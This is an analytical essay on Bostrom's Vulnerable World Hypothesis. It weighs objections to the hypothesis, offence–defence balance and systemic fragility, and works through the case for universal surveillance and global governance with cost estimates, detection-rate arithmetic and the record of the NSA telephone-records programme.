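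Hanson worries more generally that, as the legal saying goes, "bad cases make bad law". If one person imagines an unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent, another can imagine one that it would cause, and it may be very hard to weigh the two. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) discusses a similar problem, "Pascal's mugging", in which a great many hypotheses with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes make rational decisions impossible. The paper argues that before acting on such a hypothesis, people need a credible lower bound on its probability and a survey of rival hypotheses with as much expected harm. Few people would call the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis tiny, but nobody has a well-founded lower bound for it.

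### Is the hypothesis trivially true?

If there is a fixed chance of devastation every year, devastation is almost certain eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one devastating event in 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 5,000 years it is over 99 per cent. A sceptic could complain that the hypothesis is nearly trivial, because almost any possible event will happen given enough time.

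Bostrom's hypothesis requires more than a small, constant risk that adds up over time. He predicts that people will attain "a set of capabilities" that make devastation extremely likely. If the risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year, devastation becomes likely because enough time passes, not because of any new capability. A constant risk of asteroid impacts would also devastate civilization eventually, but Bostrom sets natural dangers aside. In his "moderately easy bio-doom", by contrast, a new technology raises the risk so much that civilization would probably last only a few years.

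Bostrom does not say how soon devastation has to follow. If "extremely likely" means a probability of 95 per cent, the annual risk must be about 26 per cent to reach that probability within ten years. For a century it need be only 3 per cent, and for a thousand years 0.3 per cent. With no time limit, any constant annual risk is enough, and today's nuclear arsenals might already qualify. The hypothesis is therefore informative only if it includes a time limit. A sensible choice would be the time a civilization needs to notice the danger and change its institutions, which is probably decades.

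The objection that the hypothesis is trivial also assumes that the annual risk never falls towards zero. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and shrinks by a hundredth of its value each year, the probability that devastation ever occurs is less than 10 per cent.

The word "sufficiently" also makes the hypothesis hard to test. If devastation never comes, a defender can always say that civilization must have sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. The way to prevent this is to judge whether a world has left that condition before the outcome is known, based on its policing, global governance and range of human motives.

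Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Inventing a cheap technology that wiped everyone out could refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but even that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. The two hypotheses are the ends of a continuum, so a person who thinks the chance of a vulnerable world is 40 per cent accepts neither. Nielsen believed in a friendly world for most of his life and now has doubts. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly world as obvious and refuse to argue for it.

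### Inventions that change the urn

A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* criticises the urn metaphor for implying that people who keep drawing must eventually get a black ball, though the commenter acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't say so. The commenter suggests that some beneficial inventions (white balls) make those still in the urn less dangerous. A century of medical advances, for example, has reduced the risk of a human-caused pandemic. If enough inventions work like this, the risk per draw falls over time, and the total probability of disaster can stay well below 100 per cent.

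Bostrom's own amendments also make the draws less random. Besides the textures and elastic bands, he suggests that the urn must be "highly tubular", because some technologies have to come before others. No society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. People can therefore partly foresee what is coming, but this does not necessarily reduce the danger. Researchers who pull out a useful invention may also pull out a harmful one attached to it by an elastic band.

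Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion holds that all the balls are gray. He compares Bostrom's urn to an urn of literature, in which some magical combination of words would drive masses of readers to suicide or murder, and calls both ideas absurd. The comparison is unfair to Bostrom. Centuries of experience with what words do to readers give little reason to expect such a text, but physics has already produced the nuclear chain reaction, which enormously increased the power of a single bomb in one step.

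The same commenter argues more convincingly that a technology's danger depends on its context. Nielsen once thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology determined whether there were any "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, cheap instructions that would let people cause a catastrophe. He changed his mind because accidents of history matter too. Whether a new virus starts a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, fire-resistant materials and building laws. An invention that would be a black ball in one century might therefore be a gray one in another.

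### Does technology favour attackers?

Much then depends on whether protective inventions keep up with destructive ones. Scholars of war study a version of this question, under the term "offence–defence balance". Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. At a ratio of 3, the attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that other writers use the term for the temptation to attack or the amount of damage an attack does. Damage is closer to Bostrom's concern, since an attacker can devastate civilization without holding territory.

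In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, in ground invasions and in cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, extra investment helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when spending is high.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker gets in if he finds at least one that the defender has missed. If each side has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker gets in about 39 per cent of the time. If that chance rises to 50 per cent for both sides, he gets in about 94 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, he gets in only about 9 per cent of the time, because the defender has found almost every flaw.

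The defender has to make the investment, though, a point that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses for organizations that lag in cyber defence. In the example, if the attacker finds half the flaws and the defender looks for none, the attacker gets in 99.9 per cent of the time.

Defenders seem to be in a worse position in biology than in software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a pathogen multiplies while researchers are working on a cure, and that many viruses have no cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But it also warns that the balance can shift unpredictably, partly because attackers and defenders can often use the same tools. For example, a program that finds flaws in software is useful both for repairing them and for exploiting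 them.

Defenders can sometimes make up for a disadvantage by having better tools. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that this may stop working when a field approaches a ceiling on performance, because everyone's tools are then about equally good. In the paper's example, even a very capable program for predicting protein structures might not easily find cures for poisons that someone developed with a somewhat weaker program. Bostrom considers the extreme case, in which no protective invention would end the vulnerability because destruction still has the advantage at "technological maturity", when people have nearly as much control over nature as is feasible.

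An advantage for attackers does not by itself lead to devastation. During the Cold War, neither superpower could block a nuclear missile attack (the United States tried to build a shield and failed), but each could retaliate, and neither attacked. The threat of retaliation does much less to deter the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. An attacker's advantage is therefore most worrying in technologies that individuals can use, and the evidence for such an advantage is strongest in biology. The research does not show that technology favours attackers in general.

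### Fragility without a black ball

David Manheim describes a way for the hypothesis to be true even if the urn contains no black balls. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, he argues that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization's systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He replaces Bostrom's urn with a robot that explores a landscape for rewards. The robot might fall into a trap, which is the equivalent of drawing a black ball, but it might also dig so much that the ground gives way.

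His basic model is a system that works only if all its parts work. If part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ and failures are independent, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

If a system has 100 parts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. Giving every part an independent backup reduces the chance that any part and its backup both fail to about 1 per cent. But a backup provides no protection against a defect it shares with its part.

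Manheim thinks modern economies are losing their independent backups. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern one may depend on satellites, computer chips and distant servers that many other farms use too. When the 2011 tsunami hit Japan, carmakers found that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Firms also have too little incentive to prevent such failures, because a firm can lose no more than what it owns, even if its collapse does far greater harm to others. Moderate precautions may make matters worse by preventing the small failures that would have exposed the problem, so that the system is larger and more interconnected when it finally fails.

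Manheim lists assumptions that his hypothesis depends on. At least one critical system must keep becoming more efficient in ways that make it less resilient. Economic growth must not produce such abundance that resilience becomes cheap. Fragility must also stay hard to detect. For civilization to collapse, people must have lost the ability to return to simpler systems, and failures must spread or strike many systems at once. He thinks the risk is "likely not yet critical", and he acknowledges that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be. This is a serious problem for the claim that fragility is inevitable, although he replies that engineers prepare for the faults they expect. His examples show that large, unexpected failures can happen, but none comes close to cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade.

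If Manheim is right, the hypothesis is more likely to be true but provides less support for surveillance. The collapse he describes could happen without anyone intending it, so he concludes that preventive policing would not reduce the risk. He recommends investing in resilient technologies instead. The case for policing individuals depends mainly on the probability of a Type-1 vulnerability, which may be much lower than the probability that the hypothesis is true.

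### What would change the estimate

These arguments support Bostrom's claim that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, mainly because the safe record so far comes from less powerful technologies and biology may favour attackers. They do not show the stronger claim that the hypothesis is more likely true than false.

The data series that Hanson asked for would help test the hypothesis. A Type-1 vulnerability would be more likely if the harm that a small team could do with a given budget and skill had been growing steadily. It would be more likely still if a few people with ordinary equipment managed to do dangerous work that had previously needed a state laboratory. It would be less likely if researchers found that highly destructive technologies generally need something scarce, as nuclear weapons need fissile material, or if defences against new pathogens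 became faster and cheaper than the pathogens.

Bostrom cites work suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. If navies learned to track every missile submarine, a Type-2a vulnerability would become more likely. Researchers could assess Manheim's hypothesis by measuring how many essential industries share a supplier and how quickly they recover when that supplier fails. One study he cites found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

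Further years without a catastrophe would make the hypothesis only slightly less likely, because it doesn't specify when the dangerous capabilities would arrive. The most direct evidence for it would be an actual recipe for ruin. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he is tempted to search for one, but he thinks scientists should resist, since proving that such a recipe exists might require discovering it.

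## Why does the argument lead to surveillance of everyone?

Nobody knows which invention might turn out to be a black ball, so a remedy designed for one danger may be useless against the next. Bostrom therefore asks what would protect civilization no matter what is invented. He arrives at surveillance by elimination, arguing that each of the other ways to stabilize a vulnerable world fails in important cases.

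### The argument in steps

Bostrom does not set out his reasoning as a list. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, it amounts to this:

1. Technological development will continue, and it may produce a weapon that is both hugely destructive and easy to use.
2. Some people would use such a weapon, and no realistic programme could reduce their number to zero.
3. Governments cannot count on keeping the method secret or the materials out of reach.
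4. The threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to pay any price.
5. A general protection must therefore stop attackers after they start preparing and before they act.
6. Nobody can reliably pick out the attackers in advance, so states would have to watch everyone continuously.
7. The world may get too little warning to build such a system after the discovery, and a gap in one country could be enough for disaster.
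8. So a general capacity to survive Type-1 technologies requires surveillance of everyone, everywhere, that is ready before the danger appears, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

This conclusion is the basis of Bostrom's *pro tanto* reason for surveillance.

### The options he rejects

Halting technological development completely is unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks the resulting stagnation would be a catastrophe anyway. Slowing only the dangerous technologies could give people more time to prepare, but it does not solve the problem if someone eventually develops the weapon and nobody has found a defence.

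Changing people's motives is more promising when only a few decision-makers matter. Bostrom remarks that the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the two superpowers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But when one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, a programme to change motives would have to reform every potential attacker to prevent it.

Changing motives enough to prevent a Type-2b disaster, in which many people each do a little harm, is also hard. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income, and that devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of them, judging by how little most people give to global charity. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them instead of 1,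 this would prevent the disaster only if the action saved them between 1 and 2 per cent of their income. He concedes that charity may be a poor guide, because people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

The easy nukes story suggests why secrecy fails, and past attempts at secrecy give some support. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, American defence agencies can block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but the act does not bind an inventor who never applies for one. American agencies also tried and failed to stop people from publishing and using strong encryption. When scientists discussed whether to withhold research on avian flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Bostrom acknowledges that this record is biased, because a successfully suppressed discovery might leave no public trace.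 But even perfect secrecy would not stop someone else from making the same discovery.

Restricting materials works well when a weapon needs something scarce, as real nuclear weapons do, but not when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass, metal and batteries in easy nukes. Deterrence fails because some members of the apocalyptic residual would attack even if they were certain the police would catch them.

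More caution could help prevent an accident, but only if careless developers do not follow the careful one. Caution does almost nothing to stop someone who wants to cause harm. Risk assessment prevents harm only if somebody acts on the findings, and publishing them could give an attacker ideas.

Bostrom shows that each of these measures fails in some cases, but a combination might do better than any one of them. If an attacker had to get past five independent obstacles, and each stopped 60 per cent of the attempts that reached it, only about 1 per cent of attempts would succeed. In the "easy nukes" scenario, however, the obstacles all fail together, because the instructions are public, the ingredients are common and the attacker does not fear punishment. The argument by elimination is convincing for a technology like that, but less so for one that needs some skill, equipment and help, where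 several partial measures could each stop a share of the attempts.

### Why watch everyone?

In the easy nukes world, a man who wants to destroy a city has read the instructions and has the ingredients in his kitchen. Punishing him afterwards will not bring the city back or deter the next attacker. Unless the city can withstand the explosion, the police have to stop him while he is building the bomb, so somebody has to notice what he is doing.

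Whether anyone could notice preparations for an attack depends on the weapon. Bostrom mentions how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. He finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could stabilize "a considerable chunk" of the Type-1 cases. He rejects the other measures because they are not general, but surveillance would not cover every case either, only more cases than they do.

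The argument moves from watching suspects to watching everyone because the potential attackers are so varied. Many would have no criminal record, so any list of suspects could miss some of them. Bostrom and van der Merwe write that if the technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use, even one person evading the network would be "completely unacceptable".

If the weapon were less destructive, surveillance could miss more attackers without civilization being devastated. In the earlier example, 8,200 would-be attackers can each kill a million people. If a system watched 90 per cent of the population and stopped every attacker it watched, about 820 attacks would still succeed, killing about 820 million people. Partial coverage is therefore unattractive even when it keeps the death toll below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization, because the toll could still be unacceptable.

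### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates "a really intensive level of surveillance" with a sketch called the High-tech Panopticon. The original Panopticon was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. He chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of uses such a system could have.

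The tag carries microphones and cameras pointing in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI programs classify the wearer's activity in real time from his hand movements, the objects near him and other clues. If they detect something suspicious, they send the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed day and night.

A "freedom officer" there watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings, the police may arrest him. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which in this imagined society include most buildings and vehicles.

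The sketch includes some safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other AI programs and human supervisors monitor everything the officers do, to prevent abuse. Bostrom suggests that the system could also send an anonymous version of a suspicious recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass the full version to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation.

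These safeguards restrict who may look at the recordings and when, but they don't limit what the tag records. A camera that captures everything its wearer sees also records his screen and his typing, so Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption. They would see a private message before the sender's computer encrypted it.

Bostrom thinks a society could approach the High-tech Panopticon gradually, without ever deciding to build it, until only a small step remained. Several countries already use ankle tags as an alternative to prison, many police officers wear cameras, and nearly everyone carries a phone that can track its owner. Advertisers want more data, the public wants protection from child abuse and terrorism, and authoritarian governments want to suppress opposition.

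### Jailing or tagging suspects

A government that doesn't monitor everyone might try something cruder after an attack. Bostrom imagines a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

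If the police could find all 8,200 members of the residual at that ratio, they would also jail 820,000 innocent people, or about one person in 10,000 worldwide. That would be a great injustice to them, but universal surveillance would affect far more people.

People who would carry out such an attack are hard to identify in advance. If one person in a million would do it, an indicator would have to be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among everyone else to raise the estimate for a particular person to 1 per cent. A violent remark online or an interest in explosives would be much weaker evidence than that. The police might reach 1 per cent for a few careless plotters, but the rest would remain free, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe with a sufficiently destructive weapon.

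Milder versions have the same limitation. Bostrom suggests that the authorities could deny suspects access to dangerous equipment, or require only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear the tags. Either might help against a weapon that requires a laboratory. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a ban would have to cover batteries and window glass, and a first-time attacker would probably not be on the list.

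Several American police departments have tried to predict crime with systems developed with private companies, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems can assist authoritarian rule. The paper warns that such systems let governments repress their opponents pre-emptively. Predictive policing systems can be trained on records of ordinary crimes, but there are no records of past attempts to destroy civilization with a technology that does not exist yet.

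### What would it cost?

Bostrom writes that the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 per cent of its GDP if the price of monitoring one person fell to about $140 a year. He does not estimate the actual price, but he thinks falling hardware costs and better AI may soon bring it down to that level.

With about 7.7 billion people in 2019, the system would have cost $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, which was a little under $90 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the share was 0.8 per cent. The claim that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP was therefore correct at purchasing power parity but slightly too low at market exchange rates.

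For today's 8.2 billion people, the system would cost $1.15 trillion, which is close to 1 per cent of world GDP at market rates and about 0.6 per cent at purchasing power parity. Market rates are probably better for measuring the cost of hardware, since countries buy cameras and computer chips at world prices, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local staff. But part of the growth in GDP since 2019 is inflation, which would also make the system more expensive.

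A cost of $140 per person a year would burden poor countries far more than rich ones. It would be 14 per cent of output in a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, but less than 0.2 per cent in one that produces $80,000. Since the system must include everyone, rich countries would have to pay for much of the surveillance in poor ones.

The price also depends on details that Bostrom leaves open, such as how long the system keeps its recordings. A video stream at one megabit per second produces 3.9 terabytes a year, so one stream for every person in the world would produce about 32 billion terabytes. Deleting unsuspicious recordings after a day would cut the storage needed to a few percent of that at most, but investigators could then no longer look back at what a suspect did last month. A budget of $140 per person per year is about 1.6 cents an hour, which has to cover the device,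 the data connection, the AI analysis and the officers.

The trend in costs supports Bostrom. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed for large-scale surveillance, because software now does work that once took huge numbers of informants and clerks. Bostrom adds that at $140 a person the Panopticon would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would remove much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. This saving depends on the Panopticon preventing that much crime. He also estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms during the Cold War. The Panopticon would cost that much in about nine years, so the expense alone does not rule it out.

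### Why build it before the danger appears?

Bostrom argues that if we wait until somebody discovers a black ball, there may not be time to build a surveillance system. A biology laboratory might publish a paper in *Science* one week, and a blogger looking for readers might explain the next week how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. The authorities might then have only hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, even after the public had agreed to it.

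Bostrom also doubts that a visible danger would produce agreement quickly. Both superpowers recognized the risk of nuclear war and could have reduced it substantially by dismantling most of their weapons, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. This example is a better guide to treaties than to domestic surveillance, which governments have been expanding much faster. He cites the Montreal Protocol, under which states dealt with ozone depletion, as a case that went better.

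As a compromise, Bostrom proposes building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby. The state could watch everyone but would at first use far less than the system's full capacity. Because the capacity for preventive policing would exist, the world would already have left one part of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government needs only to switch the system on.

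Standby helps only if the authorities can switch the system on faster than an attacker can prepare. In "very easy nukes", the bomb takes an afternoon to make, so even a one-day delay would be too late to stop the quickest attackers. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" takes five people a year. A system that took several months to activate might still catch them, but one that took ten years to build from scratch would not. The case for standby is therefore strongest for weapons that take weeks or months to make, because the system would already have to be running to stop the easiest ones.

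Engineers must also know what the software should look for. In the easy nukes world, nobody would have had a reason to find a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass suspicious before the discovery. Once the instructions were public, engineers would have to quickly train the system to recognize the new weapon, while the first attackers would be learning to build it from the same instructions.

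The drawback is that the system could exist for decades before anyone needs it. Bostrom gives no estimate of the yearly chance of such a discovery, but suppose it is 1 per cent and the system takes ten years to build. If work starts today, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the discovery comes before the system is ready. If work starts only after the discovery, there is a 63 per cent chance that the discovery comes within a century, with no system in place. But the average wait for the discovery is 100 years, so a system started today would exist for about 90 years on average before it was needed for its original purpose. A lower yearly chance would make the wait longer and give successive governments more time to misuse the system.

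### Why one state's refusal matters

Even a perfect surveillance system can stop only attacks prepared in the territory it covers. If one release of a pathogen can kill billions, an attacker needs only one unmonitored country in which to prepare it. Bostrom concludes that it would then be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the necessary controls.

Bostrom writes that a state which refused such surveillance, perhaps because its constitution guarantees privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". Even if its institutions worked admirably in other respects, he compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He argues that the rest of the world would have grounds for complaint because the refusal puts everybody else in danger.

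Voluntary agreement is unlikely to be enough. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of taking part, the chance that all of them would is about 14 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is 82 per cent. Bostrom therefore adds strong global governance, which could compel the few states that refuse. Bostrom and van der Merwe describe this as a world order with one decision-making entity, a "singleton". It could be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they do not say which would be best.

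Bostrom acknowledges that this capacity need not be legitimate to work. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. He is describing what would stabilize the world, whether or not it would be just.

Bostrom uses the word "delinquent" only for states in a world where the pathogen already exists and surveillance is the only safeguard. He also allows for "whatever other mechanisms" would prevent misuse with virtually perfect reliability, so a state that found another equally good method would not be delinquent. The passage does not condemn a country that protects its citizens' privacy today. But the timing argument makes this limit harder to keep, because if the system has to exist before the discovery, states that do not want it would also have to be pressured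 before the discovery.

Global governance also has a separate purpose in Type-2a cases, where the danger comes from states. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. Domestic surveillance might make this danger worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. A state that used surveillance to control its population more tightly might be more dangerous to its neighbours, even if it were safer from lone attackers.

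### A general protection and a necessary one

Bostrom makes a good case that a *general* protection against Type-1 technologies would require something like universal surveillance, but it does not follow that the world needs a general protection. A narrower one may be reasonable if the remaining risks are small enough. For example, if every black ball that people ever draw requires a rare ingredient, then controlling rare ingredients will be enough.

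Oxford University's student newspaper, Cherwell, missed this distinction in 2019. Its article *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* reported that Bostrom had "argued in favour of mass surveillance" in his TED talk. He told the paper that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and that it describes what a general capacity to stabilize civilization would require. A commenter under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* similarly objects to the post's description of surveillance as Bostrom's plan for a "one-size-fits-all antidote". The commenter is right that Bostrom proposes no such plan, but Bostrom does say that surveillance and global governance together could stabilize "most vulnerabilities", which is close to "one-size-fits-all".

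Bostrom ties the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This is a fair approximation for the two together, but it overstates the case for surveillance alone, because watching individuals helps mainly with Type-1 vulnerabilities.

Suppose someone thinks the hypothesis is 40 per cent likely, and that a Type-1 technology accounts for half of that probability. Suppose also that narrower measures would fail in half of those cases, and that surveillance would succeed in half of the cases that remain. The probability that universal surveillance saves civilization where narrower measures would fail is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. With billions of lives at stake, a 5 per cent chance is still a serious reason for surveillance, but it is an eighth of the original 40 per cent. These fractions are guesses, and someone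 who thought narrower measures were hopeless would get a higher figure.

The argument also supports only a particular kind of policing, which Bostrom describes as a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. It does not support surveillance to catch tax cheats or monitor protesters. It also differs from the usual case for surveillance against terrorism, since he considers the attacks of 11 September 2001 "insignificantly small-scale" by the standard of his paper.

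Bostrom also doesn't think the danger has arrived. In an interview that the Kurdish magazine Gulan had published by February 2026, he said that AI and biotechnology were "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. Someone who accepts the timing argument could see this as a reason to start building the surveillance system now. But the remaining time could also be used to work on vaccines, laboratory controls and other defences, and any success there would make it less likely that the world ever needs the system.

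## Could surveillance stop nearly every attempt?

Universal surveillance would protect civilization from a Type-1 technology only if the police caught almost everyone who tried to use it. Their chances of doing so depend, as Bostrom notes, on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and how closely they resemble innocent behaviour.

### Time, visibility and resemblance

The longer an attack takes to prepare, the more chances the police have to notice it. If they have an independent chance *d* of noticing an attacker on each day he works, he goes unnoticed for *t* days with probability (1 − *d*)ᵗ. If *d* is 1 per cent, someone who builds a bomb in an afternoon has a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice, while someone who needs a year has a 2.6 per cent chance. A team of five working for a year has 1,825 person-days of exposure, so its chance of escaping is about one in 90 million.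 On these assumptions, the team in "moderately easy bio-doom" is far easier to stop than the lone bomb-maker in "very easy nukes", although its weapon is much deadlier.

However, assuming independence overstates the chance of detection. Software that misses an activity one day because it resembles ordinary work will probably miss it the next day too. If an attacker's preparations look identical to lawful work, *d* is close to zero, and a year of surveillance does little to raise the chance of catching the attacker.

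Suppose that in the easy nukes world one person in a thousand handles a battery, some metal and some glass together on a given day, perhaps to mend a torch. Software that flagged this combination would raise 8.2 million false alarms a day. Engineers could reduce the false alarms by making the software wait for the exact arrangement that causes an explosion. But that arrangement might appear only minutes before the bomb was ready, which may be too late for the police to respond.

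### One attacker in a million

Rare targets are hard to find even with an accurate test. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, illustrate this with an imaginary disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test for it detects 99 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. If doctors tested 300 million Americans, they would find 297,000 of the 300,000 sick people, but they would also send nearly three million healthy people for an unnecessary biopsy.

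That is about ten false alarms for every real case. If one person in a million were an attacker, the same test would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. A useful monitoring system would therefore need a much lower false alarm rate.

Suppose a system flags 99 per cent of would-be attackers and 0.01 per cent of everyone else. In a population of 8.2 billion that includes 8,200 would-be attackers, it flags 8,118 of them and misses 82. It also flags about 820,000 innocent people, or about 100 for each attacker, so a flagged person has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being an attacker. That is enough to justify a closer look, but police who assumed that any particular suspect was an attacker would almost certainly be wrong.

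If each of the 82 attackers the system misses kills a million people, 82 million people die. That would be a disaster, but it is far below Bostrom's threshold of about 1.23 billion deaths, and civilization would survive it. If a single attacker can kill billions, one miss is enough to devastate civilization. The table shows how accurate the system would have to be, assuming all 8,200 people have the weapon and everyone the system misses succeeds.

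| Share of attackers stopped | Expected number missed | Expected deaths if each kills a million | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 | 82 million | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | 8.2 million | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.82 | 820,000 | 56% |
| 99.999% | 0.082 | 82,000 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0082 | 8,200 | 0.8% |

The requirement is much lower if the weapon is hard to use. In the earlier example, where few of the 8,200 had the means to attack, stopping 99 per cent of them would cut the chance of at least one success from 56 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If a new group of the same size appeared every decade, the risk over a century would still be about 8 per cent, but that is far lower than it would be without surveillance. An imperfect system could therefore be very valuable against a weapon that takes skill and time to use. It would do much less against the easiest and deadliest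 weapons, which are the ones that make universal surveillance seem necessary.

### Screening every day

The High-tech Panopticon would watch people continuously, so an attacker who escaped notice once would have to escape again. If its errors were independent from day to day, a system with a 99 per cent detection rate would miss 82 attackers on the first day. The expected number still at large would fall to 0.82 after the second day and to less than 0.01 after the third.

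But some errors would last. Suppose 8 of the 82 attackers work in places the sensors cover badly, or have jobs that provide an innocent explanation for everything they do. Repeating the check would catch the other 74 within a few days but might never catch those 8. It would also fail to stop anyone who finished the weapon on the first day.

False alarms accumulate too. If the system wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of people each day, it would produce about 300 million false alarms a year. If the errors were independent, about 3.6 per cent of the world's people would be flagged at least once a year. If they were not, the alarms would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as chemists and electricians, and officers might stop taking those alarms seriously.

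Reviewing the alarms would require a large staff, but not an impossible one. If each review takes 15 minutes, 820,000 alarms a day would require about 26,000 officers working eight-hour days. If the software made a separate judgement every waking hour with the same error rate, about 410,000 officers would be needed. If it made one judgement a day with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 2.6 million would be needed.

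The officers would also make mistakes. To stop an attack, the software has to detect it, an officer has to take the alarm seriously, and the police have to arrive in time. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the whole process works 97 per cent of the time, and 244 of the 8,200 attackers get through instead of 82.

### What bulk telephone records found

No government has built anything like the High-tech Panopticon, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) began storing records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press in 2013.

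The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examined twelve cases that the intelligence agencies had put forward as successes for the programme. The Board is an independent, bipartisan agency within the executive branch, and it had access to classified material. The records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots in seven cases, indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection in five, and helped investigators set priorities quickly in four, with some cases counted more than once.

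The Board found no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover or disrupt a terrorist plot. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist organization but was not planning an attack. The FBI might have found him anyway. A review group appointed by President Obama had also concluded, in December 2013, that the call records had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could readily have obtained them with conventional court orders.

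Bulk collection let an analyst search five years of records almost instantly, while telephone companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. It also let him trace contacts up to three steps away from a suspicious number. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found little evidence that these advantages had produced results that investigators could not have achieved with targeted requests. The board accepted that an intelligence tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue, but it thought that a programme this intrusive needed stronger evidence.

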